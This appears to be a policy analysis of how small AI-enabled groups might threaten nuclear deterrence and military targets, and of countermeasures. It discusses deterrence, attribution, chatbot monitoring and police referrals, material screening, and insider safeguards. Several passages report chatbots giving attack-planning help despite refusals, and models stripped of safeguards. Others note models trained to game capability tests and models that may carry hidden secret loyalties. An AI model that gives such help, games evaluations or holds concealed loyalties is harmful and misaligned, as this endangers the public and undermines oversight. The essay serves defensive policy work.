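Fearon argues that a state worried about its deterrent could build decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, cut its command systems off from outside networks, or develop nuclear delivery systems that missile defences can't stop. Russia is already working on a nuclear-armed underwater drone called Poseidon, apparently in part because of American missile defence.

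He also argues that an attacker could never be confident of success. A disarming strike involves thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody can rehearse it against the real target. If 1,000 steps all had to work and each had a 99.9% chance, the plan would succeed only about 37% of the time. Planners could add backups, but they would still be trusting a simulation, and their country would lose cities if it was wrong. Fearon adds that better AI might improve the simulation without giving anyone a good way to confirm the improvement.

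He concedes that AI might make a first strike more likely to succeed against a rival's current forces, and that the rival's efforts to restore its deterrent could be expensive and dangerous. He also accepts that none of his countermeasures would help if AI could control people's minds on a large scale, though he considers this fanciful.

The dispute depends largely on speed. Generous and colleagues point out that even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade. Work on the first of a new class of American missile submarines formally began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031. If Pimpale's figure of two to five years is right, a defender that relied on programmes like these would be too late. He also thinks a country with better AI could keep improving its attack faster than the victim could improve its defences.

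Some countermeasures are much faster. A country can disperse mobile launchers or send more submarines to sea within days or weeks. Pimpale acknowledges that defenders could build tunnels and decoys relatively quickly, and that the ability to retaliate is usually easier to maintain than a defence against retaliation. The attacker in his scenario might also need around 100,000 interceptors in space, which every rival would notice.

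Fearon therefore has the better argument where a large nuclear power is watching its rivals and can respond. His argument is weaker for a country like Britain, which usually has only one armed submarine at sea, or for one whose leaders refuse to believe the signs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, likewise question whether the winner of an AI race could completely dominate the losers, and add that if it couldn't, other countries might catch up in time.

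### What a small team could add

Pimpale and Fearon are writing about states with nuclear arsenals and huge industries. Neither gives any reason to think that a few dozen people could find and destroy another country's nuclear forces. However good their AI was, they would not have the weapons to do it.

A covert team working for a nuclear state might give it limited help by stealing information about where weapons are or delaying a decision. In Pimpale's account, cyberattacks, strikes on leaders and attacks staged to look like somebody else's work can gain time, but the attacker still needs missiles to destroy its targets. Fearon similarly argues that disabling a command system would have only a temporary effect, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the victim restored communications.

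The team could also ruin the first strike by alerting the victim. Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible, because most weapons are then in known places. A country that caught foreign agents interfering with its nuclear command would probably go on alert and disperse its weapons. By the leak model's more pessimistic figures, a team of five working for three months before a first strike would have roughly a one-in-four chance of alerting the victim.

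A small group once affected the nuclear balance by making a first strike harder. During the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines (Green and Long 2017, *Invisible Doomsday Machines*). It kept this secret so that the Soviet Union wouldn't make its submarines quieter. A spy ring then gave the secret away, and the United States needed years to recover even part of the capability. This was probably the four-person ring of John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist. The ring's effect was strategic and lasting, but it depended on access to secrets rather than on force, and the Soviet Union got most of the benefit.

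### Whether to hide a weapon or reveal it

The submarine case is an example of a wider dilemma. Most weapons, such as a tank with a better gun, still work when the enemy knows about them. Others depend on a weakness that the enemy could repair, such as a flaw in its software. Green and Long call these clandestine capabilities. The owner can't use a hidden capability to deter or coerce anyone, but proving that it exists means the enemy can look for the weakness and fix it.

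Announcing the weapon doesn't solve the problem, because the enemy may think it is a bluff. An AI-enabled group would find it especially hard to make its threats believable, since it has no army or record of past success. It could demonstrate the weapon, but this is riskiest when the attack relies on a weakness shared by many systems, which is also what could let a few people have a large effect. Suppose the group claims that it can disable a country's power grid and blacks out one town as proof. Engineers would then search for the flaw it had used, and if the attack on the whole grid depended on the same flaw, they could fix it everywhere.

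Chechen separatists tried a demonstration of this sort in November 1995, when they told a Russian television crew where to find a container of radioactive material in a Moscow park. The news report frightened people and showed that the separatists had such material, but it also revealed where the container was. Russia didn't withdraw from Chechnya until after thousands of separatist fighters had retaken the Chechen capital the following August.

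States have more options. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) finds that states are more likely to signal a secret capability if they could replace it and if the rival may be unable to counter it. After the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States released intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that Moscow was lying. It could take this risk because it had other ways to listen and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist a costly overhaul. In the same decade, the United States allegedly hid Canopy Wing, a programme meant to disrupt Soviet military command, because the Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses it relied on fairly easily.

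A state can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s, the United States let the Soviet Union learn that its stealth aircraft were effective, and apparently fed it false technical information about them. Reviewing Green and Long's work in *Article Review 145*, Holmes (2020) concludes that hiding and revealing are not a simple either-or choice. Mahnken adds in *Selective Disclosure* that a state can benefit by revealing just enough to make rivals waste money on countermeasures. These techniques suit a large state with many programmes and an intelligence service to manage the deception, whereas a group with one good method has much less it can give away.

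Keeping the weapon secret until it is used also has drawbacks. Holmes warns that a weapon may perform badly, or not work at all, if its operators have never practised with it in realistic conditions. Practice leaves traces that others can detect, so a group that wants to stay hidden will probably rehearse too little. Secrecy also makes it harder for a government to plan. Green and Long describe American war games in which participants had to assume that a secret weapon would work without being told what it was. One participant called it "magic pixie dust". Commanders who don't know what a covert unit can do are poorly prepared to exploit its success.

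A hidden capability is therefore most useful for a single surprise attack at the start of a war the attacker already intends to fight, and much less useful for getting concessions in peacetime.

### Retaliation against an unknown attacker

An attacker that stays anonymous can avoid retaliation. But Karl Mueller, a political scientist who also writes in the Perry World House volume, observes that the attacks easiest to hide or deny may also have more limited effects. A few agents might sabotage a data centre without revealing which government sent them, but no state could bomb American AI facilities from the air and stay anonymous.

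AI could weaken this link between size and visibility. Generous and colleagues give the example of slow-acting biological weapons, since the attackers could be far away before anyone fell ill. Nuclear weapons don't offer the same opportunity today, because satellites detect missile launches and scientists can analyse the remains of a bomb.

Anonymity also limits what an attacker can gain. An anonymous attacker can weaken its victim but can't easily make the victim do anything, because a demand would reveal a motive. A government that wants a rival to withdraw from a disputed island, for example, has to say so. The attacker also can't be sure that it will never be identified. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am airliner over Lockerbie in December 1988, investigators took almost three years to charge two Libyans. UN sanctions followed, and in 2003 Libya accepted responsibility and agreed to pay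 up to $2.7 billion in compensation.

The victim may also blame the wrong party. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into American military computers. Some officials suspected Iraq, but the hackers turned out to be two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. The suspicion did not lead to war.

Governments don't always wait for proof before they retaliate. In July 1914 an Austrian official, Friedrich von Wiesner, reported that he had found no evidence that Serbia's government was behind the killing of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, although some Serbian officials had helped the assassins. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia two weeks later. The assassins, a small group, had wanted to free the South Slavs from Austrian rule, and they helped to bring about the South Slav state that emerged in 1918. But it came through a world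 war that none of them could have planned or controlled. The war killed millions of people, and Serbia lost a larger share of its population than almost any other country.

### How fear of a hidden attack can cause a war

A state may start a preventive war because it expects a rival to become too strong later. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) explains why secrecy makes this more likely. If rivals would see a state begin a programme that would greatly increase its power, their threat to attack would usually deter it from starting. If the state can hide the programme, it may be tempted to finish it before its rivals can stop it. Its rivals know this, so they may attack on suspicion alone.

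A simplified version of the rival's choice is to attack if:

q × L > C

Here q is the chance that a hidden programme exists, L is what the rival would lose if the programme succeeded, and C is what the rival would lose by fighting a preventive war. If L is 100 and C is 20, the rival attacks once q rises above 20%. At that threshold, almost four in five attacks would hit a state with no programme. If C fell to 10, the threshold would drop to 10%, and about nine in ten attacks would be mistakes. Debs and Monteiro similarly conclude that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely states are to wage it against innocent targets. They illustrate their theory with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was meant to remove weapons of mass destruction that Iraq did not have.

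Small programmes make the problem worse, because finding nothing is weak evidence that none exists, and a rival without one can't easily prove it. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is preparing a hidden attack, and its spies find nothing. If the attack would take a large programme, which the spies would find 90% of the time, the government's estimate should fall to about 2%. If it would take a team of five, which they would find 10% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 18%.

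For most small-group attacks, however, L is too low to justify a war. The greatest danger of preventive war comes from some people's belief that a state's whole AI programme could decide who dominates the world. Patell and Guest argue that this belief could lead a country to attack even if such dominance is technically impossible. Mueller agrees that leaders' beliefs matter more than the true state of the technology. He adds that China might not want to attack, because it could let the United States develop advanced AI first and then copy it.

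The leading country could promise not to use its advantage to threaten others' survival, but Patell and Guest see two reasons for rivals to doubt that promise. The gains from breaking it might be far larger than any penalty the country could accept in advance. The country's leaders might also change, or want different things once they had overwhelming power. Patell and Guest think promises could still help if rivals are unsure that dominance is possible, or expect it to be temporary, because a modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent a war.

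A small team can also carry out a preventive attack. Mueller's list of possible methods includes sabotage, cyberattacks and assassination. In November 2020 attackers, reportedly working for Israel, killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist who had led Iran's nuclear weapons work. Iran's parliament responded with a law requiring more uranium enrichment, and Iran began enriching to a much higher level in January 2021. The killing removed an important expert, but it didn't stop the programme and may have given Iran's leaders a reason to speed it up.

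Fear of hidden attacks also makes ordinary faults more dangerous. If hackers might be inside a country's systems, its commanders can't be sure whether a blank screen is a malfunction or the start of a war. Fearon thinks this could make both sides a little more cautious, because neither would trust its own weapons enough to start a war. But Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike might make states quick to fire in a crisis. They also note that two rivals may both expect to win if one doesn't know the other has already compromised its systems.

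In January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. They feared it was a missile from an American submarine, fired to blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. President Boris Yeltsin activated the briefcase he would have used to order a nuclear launch, and waited several minutes until it was clear that the rocket wasn't heading for Russia. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia of the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had told the radar crews.

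## Detecting preparations earlier and limiting the damage

Forwarding one message would probably have prevented Russia's false alarm in 1995, but stopping a real attack is harder. Governments and AI companies can try to keep dangerous capabilities away from a small group, notice its preparations, limit the damage it does, or make sure it gains nothing lasting, and each approach addresses a different assumption behind the threat.

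### Keeping capabilities out of reach

A developer can release a dangerous model in stages, or only to users it has vetted, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies so they could look for flaws in their own software before criminals had a similar tool.

Suppose defenders use this head start to fix half of their remaining flaws every two months. After four months 25% of the flaws remain, and after seven months about 9%. If they fix half every six months instead, 63% remain after four months and 45% after seven.

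Open-weight models limit how long the delay can last. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best of them were about four months behind the best closed models, and AISI put the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Astra came out in September 2026, so if AISI's range holds, a model with similar hacking skills would become available for anyone to download between about January and April 2027. The practical gap may be longer, because some developers train their models to do well on the tests used to measure it. A developer might also decide not to publish a model that dangerous.

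Restrictions also get harder to enforce as more organisations learn to build these models. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. A rule for everyone who can build a model of a given ability will eventually cover too many people to be workable. It also hinders honest users, since a filter that withholds virology information from attackers withholds it from students and scientists too.

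Chatbot refusals cost less, but they are unreliable. In late 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN tested chatbots by posing as people planning violence. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the chatbots gave practical help about 75% of the time. Claude discouraged violence in 76% of cases, while two other chatbots helped nearly every time. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, later got information for hypothetical attacks from four leading chatbots despite their refusals. The answers counted as help in such tests may add little to what a search engine would find, so these results don't measure how much chatbots increase an attacker's capabilities.

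If a model refuses 80% of dangerous requests, and each refusal is independent, a user who makes ten such requests has about an 89% chance of getting at least one answered. But each request also gives the company a chance to notice the user, so refusals work better when it monitors accounts.

That combination isn't available for a model running on the user's own computer. HeadTopics' *UN Group Warns Governments on AI Radicalization Risk* reports that Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-supported organisation, tested 162 models. The most popular closed models consistently refused to help with weapons or attacks, while open-weight models refused much less often once somebody had removed their safeguards. But the closed models may be less reliable than this suggests. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* says that, in a report by the same organisation, ChatGPT refused only 48% of requests for help with terrorist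 attacks, compared with 80% for other models.

Developers could instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is less of it for anyone to extract from the model. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face favours this over restricting the models themselves. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues found that small models trained on filtered data resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing biology. The result is encouraging, but the approach depends on every developer of a capable open-weight model adopting it.

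### What AI companies can notice

A company that runs its own model can see signs of an attack that the police would never come across. Anthropic discovered the GTG-1002 spies this way, but only after the spies had broken into several organisations.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains how the company looks for users who may be planning violence. Software scans users' conversations and behaviour, and trained staff read the flagged material in context. They can dismiss the case, send it for a deeper investigation, or ban the user. If OpenAI finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, it tells the police.

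In the best-documented case, OpenAI didn't tell the police. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed two relatives at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then six people at the local secondary school. The shooter acted alone and had no military aim, but a small group's conversations would pass through the same system.

OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but contacted the police only after the shooting. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the software had flagged descriptions of gun violence and that about a dozen employees had debated whether to call the police.

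OpenAI's ban showed the shooter that somebody had noticed, but the company did not alert anyone who could have intervened. In a letter to the Canadian government, its vice president of global policy explained that staff had not seen "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral (O'Leary, 2026). She wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, so that a user need not mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and that it would now refer the same account. She also revealed that the shooter had used a second account, which OpenAI found only after the shooter's name became public.

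People still disagree about how clear the signs were. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that reviewers had found a credible risk and recommended a referral, but OpenAI's leaders refused (Tom's Hardware, *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*). In *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, the Korean lawyer 정 (2026) notes that OpenAI denies that particular executives were involved, and that nobody has yet proved that a call to the police would have prevented the attack. Police had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns. A report from OpenAI might have changed how they saw those visits, or only led to another one.

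The records that could settle this are not public. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI is contesting an order to give documents to British Columbia's privacy commissioner. Joveski's *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (November 2026) describes new, unproven allegations that the chatbot helped the shooter in the months before the attack.

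OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no baseline for comparison. The total also does not show how many of the people referred were really planning an attack. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, and the report would be much more useful if it included the number of real planners.

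Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said OpenAI would also apply its new criteria to cases it had flagged earlier, but OpenAI didn't specifically confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

### When a company should tell the police

The police can do the most about a plot while it is still far from ready, so waiting for an imminent threat makes less sense with a group that will take months to prepare than with somebody who might attack tonight. In the Fort Dix case, the police needed more than a year to get an informant close to the plotters and make arrests.

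A simple alternative is for the company to report a user if:

p × s × H > C

Here p is the chance that the user will attack, s is the chance that a report would prevent the attack, H is the harm from the attack, and C is the harm from investigating somebody harmless. Suppose a report would stop half of all real attacks, and an attack does 1,000 times as much harm as an unnecessary investigation. The company should then report anyone with more than a 0.2% chance of attacking. At that threshold, 499 out of 500 people reported would never have attacked anyone. The threshold for a biological attack would be even lower, because H is much larger.

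In practice, a company couldn't lower its threshold this far without overwhelming the police. Each false report takes time away from real ones, so s falls and C rises. YouTube's head of UK public policy told Britain's Southport Inquiry that the authorities would be "inundated" if YouTube reported all the hate speech it removes, according to LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*. The inquiry is examining the murder of three girls at a dance class in July 2024. More reports about the killer would not have helped unless somebody acted on them. People had already referred him to Prevent, the government's counter-terrorism programme, three times, and the inquiry found that the authorities could and should have stopped him.

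Two reporting thresholds would work better. For most violence, companies could keep something like OpenAI's current rule. For plans that could kill thousands of people or disable armed forces, they could report weaker evidence much earlier, to a national unit with the expertise to judge it. Such plans should be rare enough for a small team to examine closely, though most reports would still be false because of the base-rate problem.

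Waiting for the police to request data would give much less warning. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in the first half of 2026. The company received 10 in the previous six months and disclosed data in response to one of them, according to its report for that period. More than 200 referrals in the following quarter suggest that most early leads have to come from the company.

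OpenAI already reports suspected child exploitation on a much larger scale, and sent nearly 127,000 reports to the American clearing house for such cases in the first half of 2026. American law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material once they know about it. But a violent conversation, unlike an illegal image, is useful evidence only when somebody works out what the user intends.

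### The privacy objection

A person might confide violent thoughts to a chatbot without intending to act on them. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* describes the worry that monitoring could discourage people from seeking support. In the article, Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, says current technology can't reliably tell a novelist or a scientist from someone planning a crime. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, warns that monitoring software could disproportionately flag members of minority groups.

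OpenAI has similarly argued that referring users too often could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a piece by Edelson, a law firm critical of the company.

These are good reasons to limit reporting, but refusing to report wouldn't make the conversations private, because the company already scans them and its staff read some. British Columbia adds that OpenAI's privacy policy allowed it to share users' data with the authorities to protect the public. Users have no say in who decides to share their data or what evidence is enough.

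In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the law professor Geist (2026) argues that companies should be more open about their decisions instead of reporting more people to the police. Others have proposed independent bodies that would assess threats without revealing who the users are. Such a body would be less likely than a company to put its own reputation first. It would need to work quickly, though, and in an emergency the company would have to go straight to the police.

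A company may also have a legal reason not to look for dangerous conversations, since one that actively searches for them may carry more responsibility than one that sees nothing, as the column by 정 points out. Governments could reduce this incentive by requiring basic monitoring and protecting companies that report in good faith. In June 2026, Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, which would set safety requirements for chatbots and create a regulator to enforce them (Government of Canada, 2026). The new duties would include procedures for users at risk of suicide or self-harm (CFJC Today, *Ottawa moves to bar kids under 16 from social media, regulate chatbots*, 2026).

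### Screening orders for scarce materials

People who run an open-weight model privately can avoid an AI company's monitoring, but they still have to obtain materials. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check orders against lists of dangerous sequences and verify customers' identities. Many do this voluntarily through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009.

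Screening takes staff time and delays some legitimate orders, though these burdens are small compared with the harm it might prevent. A supplier that screens carefully can therefore lose business to one that doesn't, which is the main argument for making screening compulsory. A 2024 US policy required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but President Trump ordered a revision in May 2025. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

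Nobody knows how many attackers screening has deterred. Tests show that screening software needs regular updates. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere reported that it had missed some sequences redesigned with AI. They worked with suppliers on an update that caught most of those sequences.

Governments use similar controls for some chemicals. Sellers in the European Union, for example, must report suspicious purchases of explosives ingredients within 24 hours. But in July 2023 the US Congress let the country's main security programme for sites with dangerous chemicals lapse.

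Controls on sales work best for materials that few people buy for legitimate uses. They are much less effective against small drones, which share parts with civilian ones, and cyberattacks may require no unusual purchases.

### Protecting bases and repairing systems

A group that gets past all these checks will do less damage if its targets are hard to destroy. Ukraine used small drones to hit Russian bombers parked in the open, and even a light roof or net could have stopped some of the drones. *Concrete Sky* (2025), a Hudson Institute study by Thomas Shugart and Timothy Walton, found that China had more than doubled its hardened aircraft shelters since the early 2010s, to over 800. In the same period, the United States had added only two within 1,000 nautical miles of the Taiwan Strait, not counting South Korea.

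A $10 million shelter that protects a $200 million aircraft pays for itself if it cuts the chance of losing the aircraft by more than five percentage points. The main objection is that a shelter strong enough to stop a drone may not stop a missile, and large bombers need much bigger shelters.

Dispersal also limits how much an attacker can destroy in one place. If Russia had spread its 24 working Tu-95MS bombers evenly across four bases, an attack on one base could have destroyed at most six, compared with up to 22 at Ukrainka. But every extra base needs mechanics, fuel and guards, and a small group may look for the base with the weakest protection.

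Counter-drone systems can jam drones or shoot them down, but the defender can easily spend more than the attacker. When about 20 Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, NATO aircraft shot some down with missiles that cost far more than the drones. Ukraine has reduced this problem with interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each.

On 6 June 2025, five days after the Spider's Web attack, President Trump signed an order creating a federal task force on drones. In August the Pentagon set up another to coordinate counter-drone work across the armed forces. A law passed in December gave trained state and local police more power to stop dangerous drones.

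New equipment is of little use to commanders who don't know whether they can legally use it. In January 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the department's policies on protecting bases from drones were inconsistent and left some important sites without clear coverage, including a base that trains F-35 pilots. The same month, the Pentagon announced rules that let commanders deal with drones beyond a base's fence.

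Those powers can disrupt civilian life. In February 2026, American aviation authorities briefly closed the airspace over El Paso, Texas, reportedly because of a dispute over the use of a counter-drone laser nearby.

European governments have made similar changes. Britain counted 266 drone incidents near its military bases in 2025, up from 126 the year before, and proposed letting military personnel bring drones down without waiting for the police. Germany moved to give its armed forces more power to shoot down drones. The European Commission proposed a network of sensors and interceptors that should start working by the end of 2026. Much of it is meant for the EU's eastern border and would be a poor defence against drones launched from a truck beside a base in Spain, so each base still needs its own protection.

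For networks and military command, the equivalent of a shelter is a backup that doesn't share the main system's weaknesses. NotPetya wiped computers throughout the Danish shipping company Maersk, including nearly all the servers that controlled access to its network. One of those servers, in Ghana, survived because a power cut had disconnected it before the attack. Maersk used its copy of the data to rebuild 4,000 servers and 45,000 other computers in about ten days. A company or an army could keep such a copy deliberately, but it would have to pay for equipment that sits unused most of the time and practise switching to it.

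### Preventing a lasting advantage

The attacker might still gain if the victim can't respond or blames someone else. Second-strike capability is the main protection against a nuclear-armed state that wants to exploit the damage. Keeping submarines at sea and missiles on the move is expensive, but nuclear powers already do it for other reasons. But such forces don't deter a sect with no territory to lose.

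Better attribution could deter attackers who do have something to lose. AI companies could keep secure records of what their agents do and be required to tell the government quickly if an agent attacks somebody. Such records might have shortened the nine days OpenAI took to trace the Hugging Face attack. Long-term records create another privacy risk, so companies would need to strictly limit who could read them. The records also wouldn't identify someone using an open-weight model.

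A government that has been attacked may need to talk to its main suspect before it retaliates. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". If an American company's agents attacked a Chinese network by mistake, Washington could use the channel to explain. But it would first have to find out what had happened, and China might respond before then.

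A hotline also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Even when a call is answered, neither side can be certain that the other's explanation is honest. Hotlines are cheap and useful when both governments want to avoid a war, but they do little if one government wants war.

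### Safeguards against insiders

An AI company's leaders can decide who monitors its systems, so safeguards against those leaders have to be outside their control. Forethought recommends that companies share their most advanced capabilities with several independent organisations, so that a few people don't have exclusive access. Independent experts should also check the models, training data and training code for secret loyalties. The company's security should work even against its senior executives.

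Wider sharing needn't conflict with keeping dangerous models away from attackers if access goes to a few trusted institutions, such as a safety institute or a parliamentary oversight body, rather than to the public. However, each institution would be another place from which a spy could steal the model.

Forethought also wants governments to buy military AI from several suppliers, and to ensure that no one person directs enough of it to carry out a coup. Systems from different suppliers may work less well together and make an army slower, but a hacker would be less likely to find one flaw that affected them all.

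Dividing the contracts equally among four companies would still leave each with a quarter of the robots, and Davidson thought even 10% could be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing. The other robots would therefore need clear rules about whom to obey in a constitutional crisis, and people with the authority to send them into action.

The main objection is that powerful leaders could remove the safeguards before attempting a coup. Forethought accepts that this is a real risk, but replies that leaders couldn't remove every safeguard alone. For example, a supplier might build software with limits that a president can't change, and a legislature can keep its own oversight powers. Some leaders might also never consider a coup unless they saw an easy opportunity. This reply is stronger for a company's executives than for a president with a loyal legislative majority, who might be able to change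 the rules legally.

### If nobody notices the preparations

Some defences can help even when monitoring, tips and suspicious suppliers fail to reveal a plot. Refusals by AI models and restricted access may have weakened the attack, even if nobody realised why the user was asking. Shelters, dispersed aircraft, backup systems and divided control of military AI still work, because they don't depend on knowing who will attack or when.

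We can estimate how much these measures could make up for worse detection. Let d be the share of attacks that defenders stop in advance, r the share of the damage that protection prevents in the others, and L the total damage there would be without either. The expected damage is:

(1 − d) × (1 − r) × L

In Kaplan's invented example, shorter preparations reduced the share of plots that officers stopped from 60% to about 35%. If protection prevents half the damage (r = 50%), expected damage rises from 20% to about 33% of L. To get back to 20%, the defender would have to raise r to about 69%. That is a large improvement, but an air force with its bombers in the open could plausibly make it.

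Limiting the damage would be much harder for biological attacks, because the disease spreads beyond the original target. Defenders need to notice the disease early even if they missed the plot. Testing sewage can reveal an outbreak before many patients reach hospital, and better ventilation and stored masks can slow its spread while scientists work on a vaccine. The first widely used COVID-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants to cut this to 100 days. An attacker could still kill many people in that time, but governments would need the same measures for a natural pandemic.
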